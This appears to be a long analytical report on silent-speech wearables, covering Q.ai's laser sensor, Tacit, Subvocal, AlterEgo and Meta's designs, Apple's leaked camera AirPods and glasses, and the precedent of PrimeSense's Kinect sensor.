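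Q.ai's biggest practical problem may be that the device sits slightly differently each time it is put on. *Sensing technologies for silent speech interfaces*, a review of sensors on, off and inside the body, lists the stability of the connection between sensor and body among the main influences on signal quality. A laser avoids the poor skin contact that troubles electrodes, but if an earbud sits a few millimetres lower than the day before, its laser spots land on different skin and measure different muscles. In its patents, Q.ai proposes choosing the best spots and prompting the wearer to adjust the sensor, but nobody has published a test of whether that is enough. A beard, heavy make-up or a long walk could also cause trouble, and these effects are untested too.

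Optical sensing may be better suited to whispering than to silent speech. The nose-pad sensor worked poorly with whispers because they hardly vibrate the bones and skin, but the cheek still moves much as it does in normal speech. An earbud could therefore use an optical sensor to detect that its wearer is whispering, so that its software keeps the sound instead of filtering it out.

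## Silent-speech products from other companies

By December 2026, two American startups, Tacit and Subvocal, were taking deposits for devices that turn mouthed words into text, but neither had shipped a finished one. A third, AlterEgo, had shown a prototype but had not announced a price or a release date. Meta had applied for a patent on reading silent speech with glasses. All four designs place a sensor other than Q.ai's laser beside the face.

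### Assistants without a keyboard

Earbuds and most smart glasses have no keyboard, so people mainly control the AI assistants in them by talking. About 250 million people use ChatGPT's voice feature each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited in TechSpot's *This startup is building headphones that allow you to talk to AI* (2026). In *Chasing silent speech* (2026), Guy Wilson argues that speech recognition only recently became good enough to replace much typing, and that AI gives people more reason to use it because delegating a complicated task takes a lot of explaining. Wilson is a co-founder of Tacit, so he has an obvious interest in the argument.

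Everyone nearby can hear a person talking to a device. Tyler Benster, Tacit's other co-founder, developed carpal tunnel syndrome from typing and dictated to his devices for nearly two years, "bothering people around me, weirding them out", as he put it. GreyB's *Meta Smart Glasses Patent Could Let You Use Them*, an analysis by a patent research firm, lists meetings, crowded trains and libraries as places where voice control fails for social reasons. That matches most people's experience, but it doesn't show how much they would pay to avoid the embarrassment. OpenAI's figure doesn't show this either, since it counts people who are already willing to speak.

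The large technology companies have good reason to be interested in silent speech, because they are all moving into wearable devices. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware startup co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, in a deal worth about $6.5 billion. The same month, Google announced that Samsung, Warby Parker and Gentle Monster would work on glasses with its Gemini assistant. In July, Amazon agreed to buy Bee, whose wristband listens to conversations and summarises them. Meta already sells glasses with a built-in display.

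Some of these companies also have a small stake in silent speech. *Tacit introduces headphones that translate silently mouthed words into text* (Ramesh, 2026) lists Amazon's Alexa Fund, Samsung NEXT, Qualcomm Ventures and the chip designer Arm among Tacit's investors. Google's investment arms had backed Q.ai before Apple bought it. But a venture stake is a cheap way to follow a technology, and it doesn't mean that Amazon or Samsung plans to build it into a product.

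### Tacit's headphones

Tacit, based in San Francisco, came out of secrecy on 1 December 2026 with $93.5 million in funding, according to its announcement (Tacit, 2026). It raised $68.5 million of that in June 2026, about five months after Apple confirmed the Q.ai purchase. Tacit's founders and investors have described the purchase as a sign of the field's potential.

The product is a pair of over-ear headphones with a small radio sensor in each earcup. A faint signal travels through the head from one ear to the other, and movements of the tongue, lips and jaw change it. Wilson compares detecting these movements to recognising a float in a sunny swimming pool by its shadow on the bottom.

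Radio can detect the tongue because radio waves travel much more slowly through muscle than through air. When the tongue fills a gap that held air, the signal arrives later in its cycle. The shift in phase is roughly

Δφ = 360° × d(n − 1) / λ

Here d is the thickness of the air that the tongue replaces, λ is the wavelength in air, and n is how many times slower the wave travels in muscle. At 2.4 gigahertz, the frequency Bluetooth uses, λ is about 12.5 cm and n is about 7, so one millimetre of tongue shifts the phase by about 17°. A radio receiver can easily measure that shift, but working out what caused it is harder, because jaw movement, swallowing or a slipping earcup can also change the signal.

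Tacit's founders turned to radio after years of work on EMG. Benster had also worked on the Stanford decoder, which reads silent speech from electrodes. Thesis9 reports that the founders' stick-on patches lost signal quality when they moved the patches to less noticeable parts of the face, and that they gave up on the patches in late 2023. They had decided that customers wouldn't wear electrodes where they work best.

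To train its software, Tacit pays people to sit in phone booths and mouth novels such as *Dracula*. About two dozen workers do this from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. each day. Ramesh reports that Tacit has more than 80,000 hours of speech data from thousands of people. If 24 people mouthed text for all 16 hours each day, they would produce that much in about seven months, so the figure is plausible. It is more than ten times the several thousand hours in Q.ai's patent. However, "speech data" could include people talking aloud, and Tacit hasn't said how much of it came from the current sensor.

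The company says this data lets the headphones work for a new wearer without personal training, but it hasn't published an error rate to support that. The only figures come from early experiments with small vocabularies. GeekRadar's *Tacit’s headphones turn mouth movements into text without spoken words* (2026) describes one in which a radio prototype connected to laboratory equipment had a word error rate of 25% on random sequences from a list of ten words. If the errors were independent, a seven-word sequence would be entirely correct only 13% of the time.

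That was an early prototype, and the test was strict in one respect because a language model can't use context to correct a random sequence. A newer system will do better on ordinary sentences, but GeekRadar points out that names and serial numbers are closer to random sequences.

People in a closed test have used the headphones to write messages and code and to prompt AI assistants. Tacit is now sending units to hundreds more people. Those units are wired and work only in English and only with computers, according to Thesis9. Benster has demonstrated "invisible speech", in which he kept his lips closed and moved only his tongue while the words appeared on a screen.

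Tacit expects to start shipping the wireless version within the continental United States in autumn 2027 if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorises the radio equipment. It costs $499, with a refundable $99 deposit. Tacit's home page, *The world’s first headphones with silent speech*, includes videos of people using the headphones at a stadium and a parade, but no figures for accuracy, delay or battery life. The company hasn't said whether the decoding will happen on the user's devices or on its servers.

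### Subvocal's glasses

Subvocal has far less money. Its founder, Aarush Yadav, announced the company's glasses on 30 October 2026 in a post on X that had 11.5 million views. He said the company had $1.3 million in funding from Afore Capital and the startup accelerator Y Combinator (Yadav, 2026).

The glasses also use radio, but they work like radar, sending low-power waves into the face and measuring how the returning signal changes as the muscles move. Schenck (2026), in *These muscle-reading wearables let you use voice input without speaking a word*, found the company's video convincing, although the hardware in it looked rough. The person in the video has to move their tongue and jaw but doesn't have to open their mouth.

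Subvocal says its prototypes can handle more than 200 words a minute. International Business Times' *What If You Could Talk To AI Without Saying A Word?* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the speed or the accuracy. The claimed speed is faster than normal speech, which is usually around 150 words a minute, but it doesn't show how many of the words the device gets right.

Customers can reserve the glasses for $199, which counts towards an early price of $499, and Subvocal expects to ship in the first quarter of 2027. That would give it at most five months to turn a rough prototype into a finished product that fits many different faces. The glasses transmit radio waves, so they will presumably also need FCC authorisation. Tacit has about 70 times as much money and has given itself until autumn. Subvocal may send early units to some customers by March, but they are unlikely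 to be as polished as ordinary consumer glasses.

### AlterEgo, from MIT to a company

AlterEgo is older than either startup and has published the results of a user test. It began as a research project at the MIT Media Lab. The project's paper, *AlterEgo* (Kapur, Kapur and Maes, 2018), presented a headset for talking to a computer silently and without visible movement. The headset reads the electrical activity of the speech muscles through electrodes on the skin and replies through bone-conduction headphones, which send sound through the bones of the face.

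The researchers first had to find where to put the electrodes. They asked people to say the same words internally four times, with 16 electrodes in different positions each time. MIT News' *Computer system transcribes words users “speak silently”* reports that seven places consistently gave signals that distinguished the words. The prototype therefore had seven arms curving from the back of the neck to the mouth and jaw. Later experiments gave similar results with only four electrodes along one side of the jaw.

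Ten people then tested the headset on arithmetic, with a vocabulary of about 20 words. Each spent about 15 minutes customizing it, which retrained only the last two layers of the neural network, and another 90 minutes doing calculations. The average accuracy was about 92%. At that rate, assuming independent errors, the headset would recognize all six words of "four eight times seven three equals" only about 61% of the time.

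UploadVR's *Alterego's 'Silent Speech' Could Be The Answer To Dictating Text In Public* also reports that the delay was about half a second. That is no problem when checking a sum, but it would be noticeable in a phone call.

At the time, MIT Media Lab's *AlterEgo* FAQ called hopes for commercialisation "premature". In September 2025, however, Arnav Kapur launched a company of the same name in Boston. Axios' *Startup lets you query AI with silent speech* (2025) describes a video in which Kapur takes notes and questions an AI agent, first by mouthing words and then by only thinking about mouthing them. If the second method works reliably, it can pick up words that a skin-movement sensor probably could not.

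The company called its device "near-telepathic", and experts criticised it for presenting a muscle sensor as a brain-computer interface. UploadVR thought the technology was real but the marketing misleading, which seems right given the 2018 research. UploadVR's reporter couldn't find out the purpose of a cable visible in the video.

AlterEgo disclosed no funding, price or launch date. Gadget Review's *MIT’s Alterego Allows Near-Telepathic Silent Communication* found no battery figures or independent durability tests, and reported that the company claims over 90% accuracy in controlled settings. MIT's prototype had reached that level seven years earlier with a vocabulary of about 20 words, so the claim is little evidence of progress unless the vocabulary has grown. MIT lists the patent on the original invention as exclusively licensed without naming the licensee, which is probably AlterEgo.

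### Meta's filing and its wristband

Meta's patent application US20260253591A1, published on 27 August 2026, describes glasses with several kinds of sensor that take over from one another. According to GreyB's analysis, ordinary microphones would handle normal speech, while contact microphones, which pick up vibrations through the skin, would help with whispers. For mouthed words, the glasses would rely on EMG electrodes and a motion sensor.

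The combination makes sense because each sensor fails in a different situation. Electrodes need good contact with the skin. Contact microphones pick up little when the voice makes no vibration, and a motion sensor can register chewing or walking as speech. The glasses could also use signals from an earbud, which sits closer to the jaw.

If the microphone picks up a voice but the other sensors detect no speech movement, the glasses can treat the voice as someone else's and ignore the command. This use doesn't require reading silent speech. Q.ai's patents contain a similar idea for isolating the wearer's voice, and both companies could probably ship this well before dictation.

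The filing's broadest claim requires sensors that touch the head or face, so a literal reading wouldn't cover a laser that measures the cheek from a distance. GreyB stresses that the filing doesn't confirm a planned product, and Meta hasn't shown one.

Meta does, however, sell a muscle-sensing device for the wrist. Its Ray-Ban Display glasses come with the Neural Band, which uses EMG to detect finger movements. Wearers can write a message by tracing letters with a finger on a table or their leg. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Meta's researchers reported a handwriting speed of about 21 words a minute with an EMG wristband, using software that worked for people it had not been trained on.

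This is the best evidence that EMG can work outside the laboratory, but it is easier to use in a wristband than in glasses. A band can hold its electrodes firmly against the skin all the way round the wrist, and people are used to wearing one. Glasses touch only the nose, temples and ears, often through hair, and none of those places is close to the lips.

### Where a laser would gain and lose

| Sensor | Contact with the skin | Power | Fit | Main blind spots |
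|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser (Q.ai) | None | Runs a laser and a fast camera | Needs a clear view of the cheek | Tongue, soft palate, skin under a beard or scarf |
| Radio (Tacit, Subvocal) | No electrical contact | Has to transmit; Tacit says less than earbuds' Bluetooth | Antennas must stay in place | Hard to separate movements that overlap in the signal |
| Electrodes (AlterEgo) | Firm | Emits nothing; needs amplifiers | Must press on bare skin near the right muscles | Muscles far from the electrodes |
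| Contact microphone and motion sensor (Meta) | Firm | Emits nothing | Depends on the pressure of the frame | Silent words for the microphone; chewing and walking for the motion sensor |

None of these companies has published power measurements that would allow a fair comparison. The neural network that decodes the words may use more energy than the sensor. If so, the choice of sensor would affect battery life less than the table suggests.

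Lasers have their clearest advantage over electrodes, because they don't need gel, patches or pressure, and their signal doesn't fade when the skin dries out. A laser also measures a small, known spot, so software can compare the chin with the upper cheek, whereas a radio signal that crosses the head mixes all the movements along its path. A laser can also sit on one side of the face, while Tacit's method needs a sensor at each ear.

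Compared with radio, reading the skin of the cheek mainly loses information about the tongue. Tacit and Subvocal have both shown people producing text with their lips closed, which makes silent speech much less conspicuous. The cheek moves very little when the mouth is closed. Q.ai's patent suggests that the skin still shows tiny movements, but nobody has published a test of reading sentences from them. Radio therefore has a real advantage if users want to speak silently without visibly mouthing words.

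Light also has to reach the skin. Long hair, a scarf or a surgical mask could block it, whereas radio passes through hair and cloth. But a hand or phone near the head could disturb a radio signal without affecting a laser aimed at the cheek.

Ultrasound competes with the laser more directly, since it also measures the outside of the face without touching it. The EchoSpeech glasses use ultrasound, and Freethink's *New smart glasses use sonar to read your lips* reports that they can learn a user's commands within minutes. Earbuds already contain the speakers and microphones that the method needs, though they point in other directions. Apple might not need a laser to recognize a few dozen commands. The laser's finer detail should help with longer messages, but no published experiment has compared the two methods on the same people.

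### Whispering, typing and the wrist

Sceptics can point out that people already have several ways to use a computer quietly, and that all of them work today.

Whispering is one alternative to silent speech. A whisper doesn't carry far, and a microphone near the mouth can record it without a laser or radio sensor. Mangalam (2026) writes in *Subvocal's glasses promise to let you talk to your computer* that AI dictation apps are now good enough for people to ramble through an entire email and get usable text in seconds. In *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer*, Ghoshal (2026) imagines an open-plan office where even the sound of typing has disappeared. Wispr AI's popular dictation product, Wispr Flow, uses a microphone, although GreyB lists a patent filing by the company on reading silent speech from the face, head and neck.

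Typing is harder to beat than the startups suggest. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (2019), Palin, Feit and colleagues measured an average of 36 words a minute on phones across 37,000 volunteers. Mouthing is several times faster, but correcting mistakes takes time. If someone mouths r words a minute, a share e of them come out wrong and each correction takes c seconds, the real speed is

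v = r / (1 + r × e × c / 60)

At 150 words a minute, with the Stanford decoder's 12.2% error rate and five seconds per correction, the formula gives about 59 words a minute. That is still faster than typing on a phone, but many people type that fast on a full-size keyboard. Mouthing 200 words a minute, as Subvocal promises, raises the result only to about 66. Lowering the error rate to 3.7%, which the same decoder achieved with audible speech, raises it to about 103. Accuracy therefore matters much more than the speed on Subvocal's order page. The formula is also generous, because it assumes users notice every mistake.

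Meta's wristband is slower than either, but it hardly matters whether a short message such as "running late, start without me" takes five seconds or 15 to write. The wearer can write with a hand under the table, without visibly mouthing words. Mouthing a long message on a train may draw almost as much attention as talking.

The case for silent speech is strongest where whispering, typing and wrist input fail. Other people can hear a whisper in a quiet room, and background noise can drown it out. Apple's earbuds nearly erased whispers when Rekimoto and colleagues tried them on a train. Typing and wrist input occupy the hands. Thad Starner, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told MIT News that silent speech would suit airport tarmacs and the decks of aircraft carriers, where people already wear heavy ear protection. Military and intelligence users may also be interested, since Tacit's investors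 include In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies.

Speech is also inherently faster than writing, most clearly when a computer has to decode both. Wilson lists brain-implant experiments in which attempted handwriting reached about 90 characters a minute, or roughly 18 words, and attempted speech reached about 62 words. Brain implants are very different from a wristband or a laser, but the results suggest that a wearable limited to handwriting will have difficulty matching the speed of one that can read speech well.

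Some people can't use the usual alternatives, typing and dictation. Benster strained his voice after switching from typing to dictation, so he could do neither without pain. People who have lost their voice but can still form words have even more to gain, and they might accept calibration and a visible headset that other customers would reject. Tacit presents its headphones partly as an accessibility tool, though Thesis9 notes that Tacit hasn't published clinical tests with such users.

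For everyone else, the most convincing use is making a long request to an AI assistant in a shared room. Such a request is tedious to type on a phone or trace with a finger, and awkward to say aloud, but it is usually still understandable if a few words are wrong. Short replies are already easy enough without silent speech, and messages to other people need more accuracy than any of these companies has yet demonstrated.

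## What leaks and later purchases show about Apple's plans

Apple was exploring silent commands about three years before Q.ai existed. In May 2019 it filed the first version of the laser-sensing application cited in Q.ai's European patent. By early December 2026, Apple had not announced a product that uses Q.ai's technology. The best clues to its plans are leaks about earbuds and glasses with cameras, and the smaller deals it has had to report to the European Commission.

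### Apple's own laser sensor

In the application, which came out in November 2020, Apple describes a wearable device that points a laser at the head and measures how the skin moves. The method, self-mixing interferometry, doesn't need a camera. Some of the reflected light re-enters the laser and changes its output, depending on whether the returning waves are in step with those inside. The output goes through one full cycle each time the skin moves half a wavelength closer or further away. For skin moving at speed v, the number of cycles per second is

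f = 2v / λ

With a 940-nanometre infrared laser, skin moving at 1 cm a second would produce a signal of about 21,000 cycles a second. A single light detector can measure a signal that fast, but a small camera couldn't.

This kind of sensor is good at measuring movement towards or away from the laser, which hardly changes the speckle pattern that Q.ai relies on. But each self-mixing laser measures only one point, so covering the cheek would take several.

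In Apple's earbud design, a laser pointed at skin inside the ear picks up vibrations from audible speech. The glasses design does the same near the temple. The designs for silent commands use larger devices, headphones and a mixed-reality headset, with a laser aimed at the skin over the jaw joint. The user forms a word with the jaw and tongue without breathing out. A sensor at the jaw joint could detect how far and how fast the mouth opens, but it would miss most lip and tongue movement, so it would suit a handful of commands better than dictation.

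The application also proposes using the laser to check that a command came from the wearer and to clean up a noisy microphone recording. Q.ai later filed for patents on similar ideas, so Apple didn't need to buy Q.ai to get the basic concept. It may have wanted the software for turning skin movement into sentences, the recordings to train it and the people who built it, but Apple hasn't confirmed this.

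### Cameras in AirPods

Rumours about AirPods with cameras also began before the purchase. In 2024 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo claimed that Apple was planning earbuds with infrared cameras. According to Stuff, Kuo expected them to improve spatial audio with Apple's Vision Pro headset and perhaps to recognise hand gestures.

Bloomberg's Mark Gurman later described a different purpose for the cameras. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that the earbuds had reached the late stages of development and that the cameras would provide visual information to Siri, as quoted in Fortune (2026). In June, Bloomberg put the launch in late 2027, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Camera-Equipped AirPods Coming in Late 2027 Alongside 20th Anniversary iPhone* (2026). Siri would answer questions about whatever the wearer was looking at, and might also give reminders and better walking directions.

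The same month, iClarified (2026) reported that Apple had lengthened the stems to fit a low-resolution camera in each earbud. A small light would come on when the earbuds sent visual data to the cloud. According to WIRED's *Why Apple Might Put Cameras Into Its Next AirPods*, the hardware was ready but Siri's image interpretation was not. Apple executives also worried about creating a privacy risk without a compelling use for the cameras.

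The launch looked closer in August, when Gurman reported that Apple was developing two versions, according to 9to5Mac's *Camera-equipped AirPods reportedly won’t launch in 2026, despite demo video leak*. Apple had postponed B798, a new generation of AirPods Pro, to 2027. B790, a modified AirPods Pro 3, seemed further along and could have come out in 2026.

On 17 August, Apple accidentally left a demonstration video in a near-final test version of macOS 26.7. In the video, a man wearing AirPods appears to ask Siri to remember the book he is looking at (Mendes, 2026, *AirPods with cameras get their clearest leak yet*). The voice-over promotes Visual Intelligence, Apple's software for recognising what a camera sees. The cameras aren't visible in the video.

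The same release contained code for managing the earbuds' sensors. Forum member pdfu examined it, and MacRumors published the findings in *Camera AirPods Code Reveals Image Capture Resolution, Status Light, Person Detection* (2026). The two earbuds take colour still images at the same moment, giving the software two angles on the same scene. In active mode, probably after a request to Siri, each camera captures 640 by 640 pixels. A passive mode captures 320 by 320 pixels to track the surroundings. 9to5Mac's *Here’s everything we learned about AirPods with cameras this week* lists five possible triggers for passive capture: nearby speech, a change in the surrounding sound, a change of posture, a turn of the head, and leaving a set area.

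The code also controls a status light on each earbud. 9to5Mac understood that the light comes on whenever the camera captures an image, which would be more often than the June report suggested. The earbuds can detect on their own whether a person is in view, but the researcher, quoted by Cult of Mac, found no code that would then withhold the image.

On 19 August Gurman reported that the camera AirPods were still due in 2027. Apple had recently taken B790, the version in the video, off its 2026 road map. MacRumors took this to mean that Apple had cancelled B790, while 9to5Mac thought it was unclear which version would ship. iClarified's *Apple's Camera AirPods Still Delayed Until 2027 Despite Leaked Demo* (2026) attributes the delay to supply-chain and software problems. Apple had not announced either version by early December. The code may therefore describe earbuds that Apple will never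 sell, and those it does sell could have different sensors.

### Could the earbuds read silent speech?

Soon after the Q.ai purchase, a theory spread that the camera AirPods would read silent speech. Saleem's *A Neat Little Theory Links Apple’s Acquisition Of Q.ai* describes infrared cameras in the earbuds that would watch small facial movements, so the wearer could dictate a message or talk to Siri on a busy train without making a sound. In April, 9to5Mac's *Apple’s upcoming AirPods Pro 3 variant could debut a groundbreaking new feature* (2026) added that cameras beside the ears seem badly placed for recognising the surroundings, so Apple probably has another main use in mind. The article presents this as its author's opinion and doesn't cite a source.

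The leaked video weakens that argument, because it shows the very use that the author doubted. The leaked hardware is also a poor match for Q.ai's patents:

| Q.ai's method | Leaked camera AirPods | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Laser light on the skin | Status light only | No |
| Sensor that can detect the laser, probably infrared | Colour cameras; no mention of infrared | Probably not |
| View of the cheek | View of the scene in front of the wearer | Partial at best |
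| 100 to 200 frames a second in use | Still images, on request or at an unknown rate | Unlikely |
| About 2,000 useful pixels per laser spot | 102,400 pixels or more per image | Yes |
| Analysis in or near the sensor | Person detection on the earbud | Partial |

The missing laser is the biggest problem, because Q.ai's speckle method depends on one. Adding an infrared laser probably wouldn't be enough, because colour cameras usually filter out infrared. A green laser would get through, but other people would see it. MacRumors points out, though, that the earbuds could have an infrared camera that doesn't appear in the code.

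Low resolution, on the other hand, isn't an obstacle. Q.ai's method throws away nearly all of each image anyway. What it needs is speed, and the leaked design seems to involve sending whole pictures to another device. At one byte per pixel, 100 of the smaller images a second would amount to

320 × 320 × 8 × 100 ≈ 82 megabits a second

from each earbud. That is about 40 times what an ordinary Bluetooth link can carry. The earbud would have to reduce the images to a few numbers before sending them, as Q.ai's inventors propose. It can already look for a person in a picture, but analysing 100 pictures a second throughout a conversation would use far more power.

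The view of the cheek is a closer match, because a forward-facing camera at the ear will probably capture some of the wearer's face at the edge of the picture. But Apple's code can reject images when something blocks the view, so the designers seem to regard a cheek in the way as a nuisance.

A weaker version of the theory could still be right. Software might track the visible edge of the cheek in ordinary pictures, without a laser, though it would need good light and a steady stream of images. The accelerometer already in AirPods, which 9to5Mac also mentions, is more promising. In the Unvoiced experiment, a motion sensor worn at the ear picked up enough jaw movement to complete most tasks. Apple might be able to use the accelerometer to offer a few silent commands without a camera.

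The timing also counts against the theory. Apple was reportedly planning these cameras by 2024, so it must have had another use in mind for them unless it was already working on silent speech. In June 2026, five months after the purchase, executives lacked a compelling use for the cameras, which would be unlikely if the earbuds could read silent speech. That is weak evidence, though, because Apple keeps projects secret even from its own staff.

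### The smart glasses

Q.ai's sensor would fit more easily in glasses than in an earbud, because the frame has more room and the sensor could point down at the cheek. Apple's first pair has the code name N50. Road to VR's *Apple’s First Smart Glasses Reportedly Set to Unveil at WWDC 2027* summarises Gurman's reports, which describe glasses with two cameras, one for photos and video and one for computer vision, plus speakers and microphones but no display. Apple had planned to show them in late 2026 and start selling them in early 2027. By July it had moved the unveiling to its developer conference in June 2027, with sales to start by the end of that year.

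Privacy was one reason for the delay. Gurman reported that the teams working on the glasses treat it as their top priority, following criticism of Meta's glasses. iClarified's *Apple Smart Glasses Now Targeted for WWDC 2027 Reveal [Report]* (2026) adds that the AI would run on the device and the glasses would not have facial recognition. A sensor that could identify the wearer or estimate their mood would make it harder for Apple to present the glasses as private, even if Apple used it only for speech.

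The latest substantial reports are from 15 November 2026. Both target dates were still in place, but software delays had made them uncertain, according to Inquisitr's *Apple plans iPhone-tethered smart glasses for 2027, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Apple had largely finalised much of the hardware. The main feature would be Siri operating apps on a paired iPhone, for example to book a car or order a coffee.

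That feature suits silent speech. Without a display or keyboard, someone booking a car would normally have to say the address aloud. Many such requests also involve choosing from a short list, such as the drinks on a menu, and other groups' experiments worked best with short lists.

But the reports don't mention a sensor that faces the wearer, and Apple would find it hard to add one now that much of the hardware is settled. The processor may be a constraint too. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Smart Glasses Prototypes Reportedly Run visionOS 28*, reports that the prototypes use a chip derived from the Apple Watch. A chip that small would probably have to leave most of the decoding to the iPhone. If Apple puts Q.ai's sensor in glasses, a second or third generation seems more likely than the first.

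### What would settle the question

A laser in a leaked parts list wouldn't be enough to show that Apple plans to use Q.ai's silent-speech technology. Apple's 2020 patent application uses a laser to detect an audible voice, and Saleem cites a July 2025 Apple patent on measuring proximity and depth with optics like those in Face ID. An infrared camera would be even weaker evidence, since Kuo's original report described other uses for it.

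Stronger evidence would be code for a sensor that faces the cheek and takes at least 100 readings a second while the wearer speaks. Apple would also need a way to calibrate the device, perhaps a screen that asks a new owner to read some sentences aloud and then mouth them, and a speech recogniser that accepts skin movement as well as sound. Finding either in Apple's software would also be evidence of the plan. A demonstration video of someone mouthing a message would leave little doubt.

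Such a leak is quite possible, since the macOS release exposed an unfinished product's cameras, capture modes and sales pitch. The release's code contains no silent-speech feature, which is reasonable evidence that B790 won't have one, but much weaker evidence about products Apple started planning after it bought Q.ai.

### Magnetic sensors and an audio app

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to tell the European Commission about many of its acquisitions, and the Commission publishes short summaries. MacTrast's *Apple Continues Its Acquiring Ways, Gulps Down Wearable Tech Firm Sonera* reproduces several from 2026. The Q.ai summary describes "a sensor-based technology for speech, biometric and audio interfaces". This summary is more informative than Apple's January statement, which didn't mention biometrics. But it still doesn't mention silent speech, and "biometric" could refer to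 anything from recognising the wearer to measuring a pulse.

Another entry concerns Sonera, a California startup that was developing magnetic sensors on a chip. iClarified's *Apple Acquires Neural Sensor Startup Sonera [Report]* (2026) dates the filing to 8 May, about three months after Apple confirmed the Q.ai purchase. The filing became public only in September. Apple bought certain assets and offered jobs to some of the staff. Sonera had raised about $20 million since 2018, including government grants. Spark Capital, an early backer, also invested in Q.ai.

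Active muscles and nerves produce both electrical signals and magnetic fields. Tissue weakens the electrical signals, and electrodes have to touch the skin to detect them, but a magnetic sensor can work without contact. In principle, Sonera's chip could therefore replace EMG electrodes on the face, without gel or pressure. MacTech (2026) explains that the sensors work at room temperature, unlike equipment that needs extreme cooling or a shielded room.

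The difficulty is that these fields are tiny. At the skin, a muscle's field is typically in the picotesla range, while the Earth's field is about 50 microtesla, millions of times stronger. If a sensor turns by just a millionth of a radian, its reading can change by

50 microtesla × 10⁻⁶ = 50 picotesla

which is as large as many muscle signals. Filtering helps, because muscle signals change faster than most head movements, but someone walking down a street would be a hard test.

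Sonera's first planned chip, the S1, was meant to read muscle signals, which are stronger and simpler than the brain's. The company pitched it for gesture control in watches and rings, not for speech. The most obvious use at Apple would be a watch that detects finger movements, much as Meta's wristband does. The watch would compete with silent speech only for short inputs, such as accepting a call or choosing a reply, and the two could also work together.

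Apple's deal with Huxe concerns what users hear through the earbuds. Huxe's founders had worked on NotebookLM, Google's AI research tool. Their app turned a user's email and calendar into spoken briefings, and users could interrupt the AI voices with questions. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»* that the service closed on 28 May. Bergmann (2026) reports in *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe* that Apple signed its agreement on 9 June. The agreement gives Apple a non-exclusive licence to the technology and allows it to offer jobs to certain employees, but Apple didn't buy the company. The price and the names of the employees who moved aren't public.

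Huxe's work would be useful in earbuds or screenless glasses, however the wearer gives commands, and has no particular connection to Q.ai. Apple's other deals in the register are also varied. They involve companies such as a maker of video effects and one that simulates plasma for manufacturing.

Apple now has at least three ways to sense what a wearer's muscles are doing: its own self-mixing lasers, Q.ai's speckle sensor and Sonera's magnetic chip. A future Apple device with silent input therefore might not use Q.ai's laser, or any laser. Having alternatives doesn't mean Apple doubts Q.ai's method. Gurman notes that Apple often develops competing versions of the same product, as it did with B790 and B798, and Sonera's technology was at an earlier stage and aimed mainly at other parts of the body.

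### The Q.ai team inside Apple

No public reports appear to have covered the founders' roles, their team or any departures since Q.ai's staff joined Apple in January. iDrop News inferred from Srouji's statement that the group would work on chips and sensors for several products rather than one. That is plausible, because Srouji's division develops underlying technologies, but it was a guess made in the week of the deal. John Ternus has since replaced Tim Cook as chief executive, and the team's place in the company may have changed too.

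Any future Apple patent applications that name Maizels, Wexler or Barliya as inventors may reveal what the three have worked on since the purchase. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so even one filed in February 2026 might not appear until August 2027. Apple will already have shown its glasses by then if it keeps to its schedule.

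## The precedent of PrimeSense and Face ID

Q.ai was the second sensor company that Maizels sold to Apple. The first, PrimeSense, supplied the 3D-sensing technology in Microsoft's original Kinect, a camera that let people play video games by moving their bodies. Apple bought PrimeSense in November 2013 and announced Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner's face, in September 2017. GV describes Q.ai as another company "so foundational" that Apple wanted to own it. The PrimeSense purchase is the closest precedent for the Q.ai deal, but the two companies were in very different positions when Apple bought them.

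### From a games camera to Apple

Maizels started PrimeSense in 2005 with Alexander Shpunt, Ophir Sharon, Dima Rais and Tamir Berliner, soon after their military service. According to Engadget's *Life after Kinect* (2013), they had a short-range prototype about a month after forming the company, and by December they had one that could track a whole person from a few feet away. Shpunt designed the initial sensor, while Maizels ran the business.

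In 2006 the founders took a prototype to a games conference, which led to a meeting with Microsoft that May. Microsoft used PrimeSense's sensor design and chip, added its own software to track players' movements, and launched Kinect on 4 November 2010. Weizmann Magazine's *Sixth sense* (2014) reports that Kinect sold eight million units in two months. By the time Apple bought PrimeSense, the sensor had worked for three years in living rooms with all kinds of people, furniture and lighting.

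PrimeSense was losing its main customer, because Microsoft had developed the next Kinect's sensor itself. PrimeSense laid off 50 of its 190 employees in 2012 and turned to Capri, a much smaller sensor meant for phones and tablets. Similarly, Q.ai's founders looked for a buyer after they failed to raise $200 million.

Apple confirmed the PrimeSense purchase on 24 November 2013 in its usual statement, which gives no purpose or plans. AllThingsD's *Apple Confirms Acquisition of 3-D Sensor Startup PrimeSense* put the price at around $360 million, citing unnamed sources. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist had reported $345 million a week earlier, and most later accounts give about $350 million. Globes reports that investors such as Silver Lake, which had joined late, received most of the money.

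Forecasts of what Apple would do with the sensor were mostly wrong. Globes' *Apple confirms $350m acquisition of Prime Sense* (2013) said it would go into an Apple television due in 2015, and perhaps into iPads that scanned people's bodies so they could buy clothes. Engadget's *Apple confirms PrimeSense buyout, paves way for motion-controlled future (updated)* (2013) expected motion control. Apple never released the television, and the sensor's best-known use was unlocking a phone. Silent speech may likewise appear in a different product from the AirPods that reporters now expect.

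### Measuring distance with dots

Kinect had an infrared laser, an infrared camera and an ordinary colour camera. *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications* (Khoshelham and Oude Elberink, 2012) explains how it measured distance. A grating splits the laser beam into a fixed pattern of dots, which land on the player and the furniture. The infrared camera sits to one side of the laser, so when a surface moves closer, the dots on it shift sideways in the camera's image, much as a raised finger seems to jump when you look at it with one eye and then the other.

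To measure the shift, the sensor needs to know where each dot would otherwise have been. Its memory holds a reference image of the pattern on a flat surface at a known distance. The chip compares small patches of the new image with this reference, finds how far each patch has moved, and calculates the distance:

Z = Z₀ / (1 + Z₀d / fb)

Z is the distance to the surface, Z₀ is the distance to the reference surface, and d is how far the dot has shifted on the camera chip. The camera's focal length, f, and the gap between the laser and the camera, b, are fixed when the device is built.

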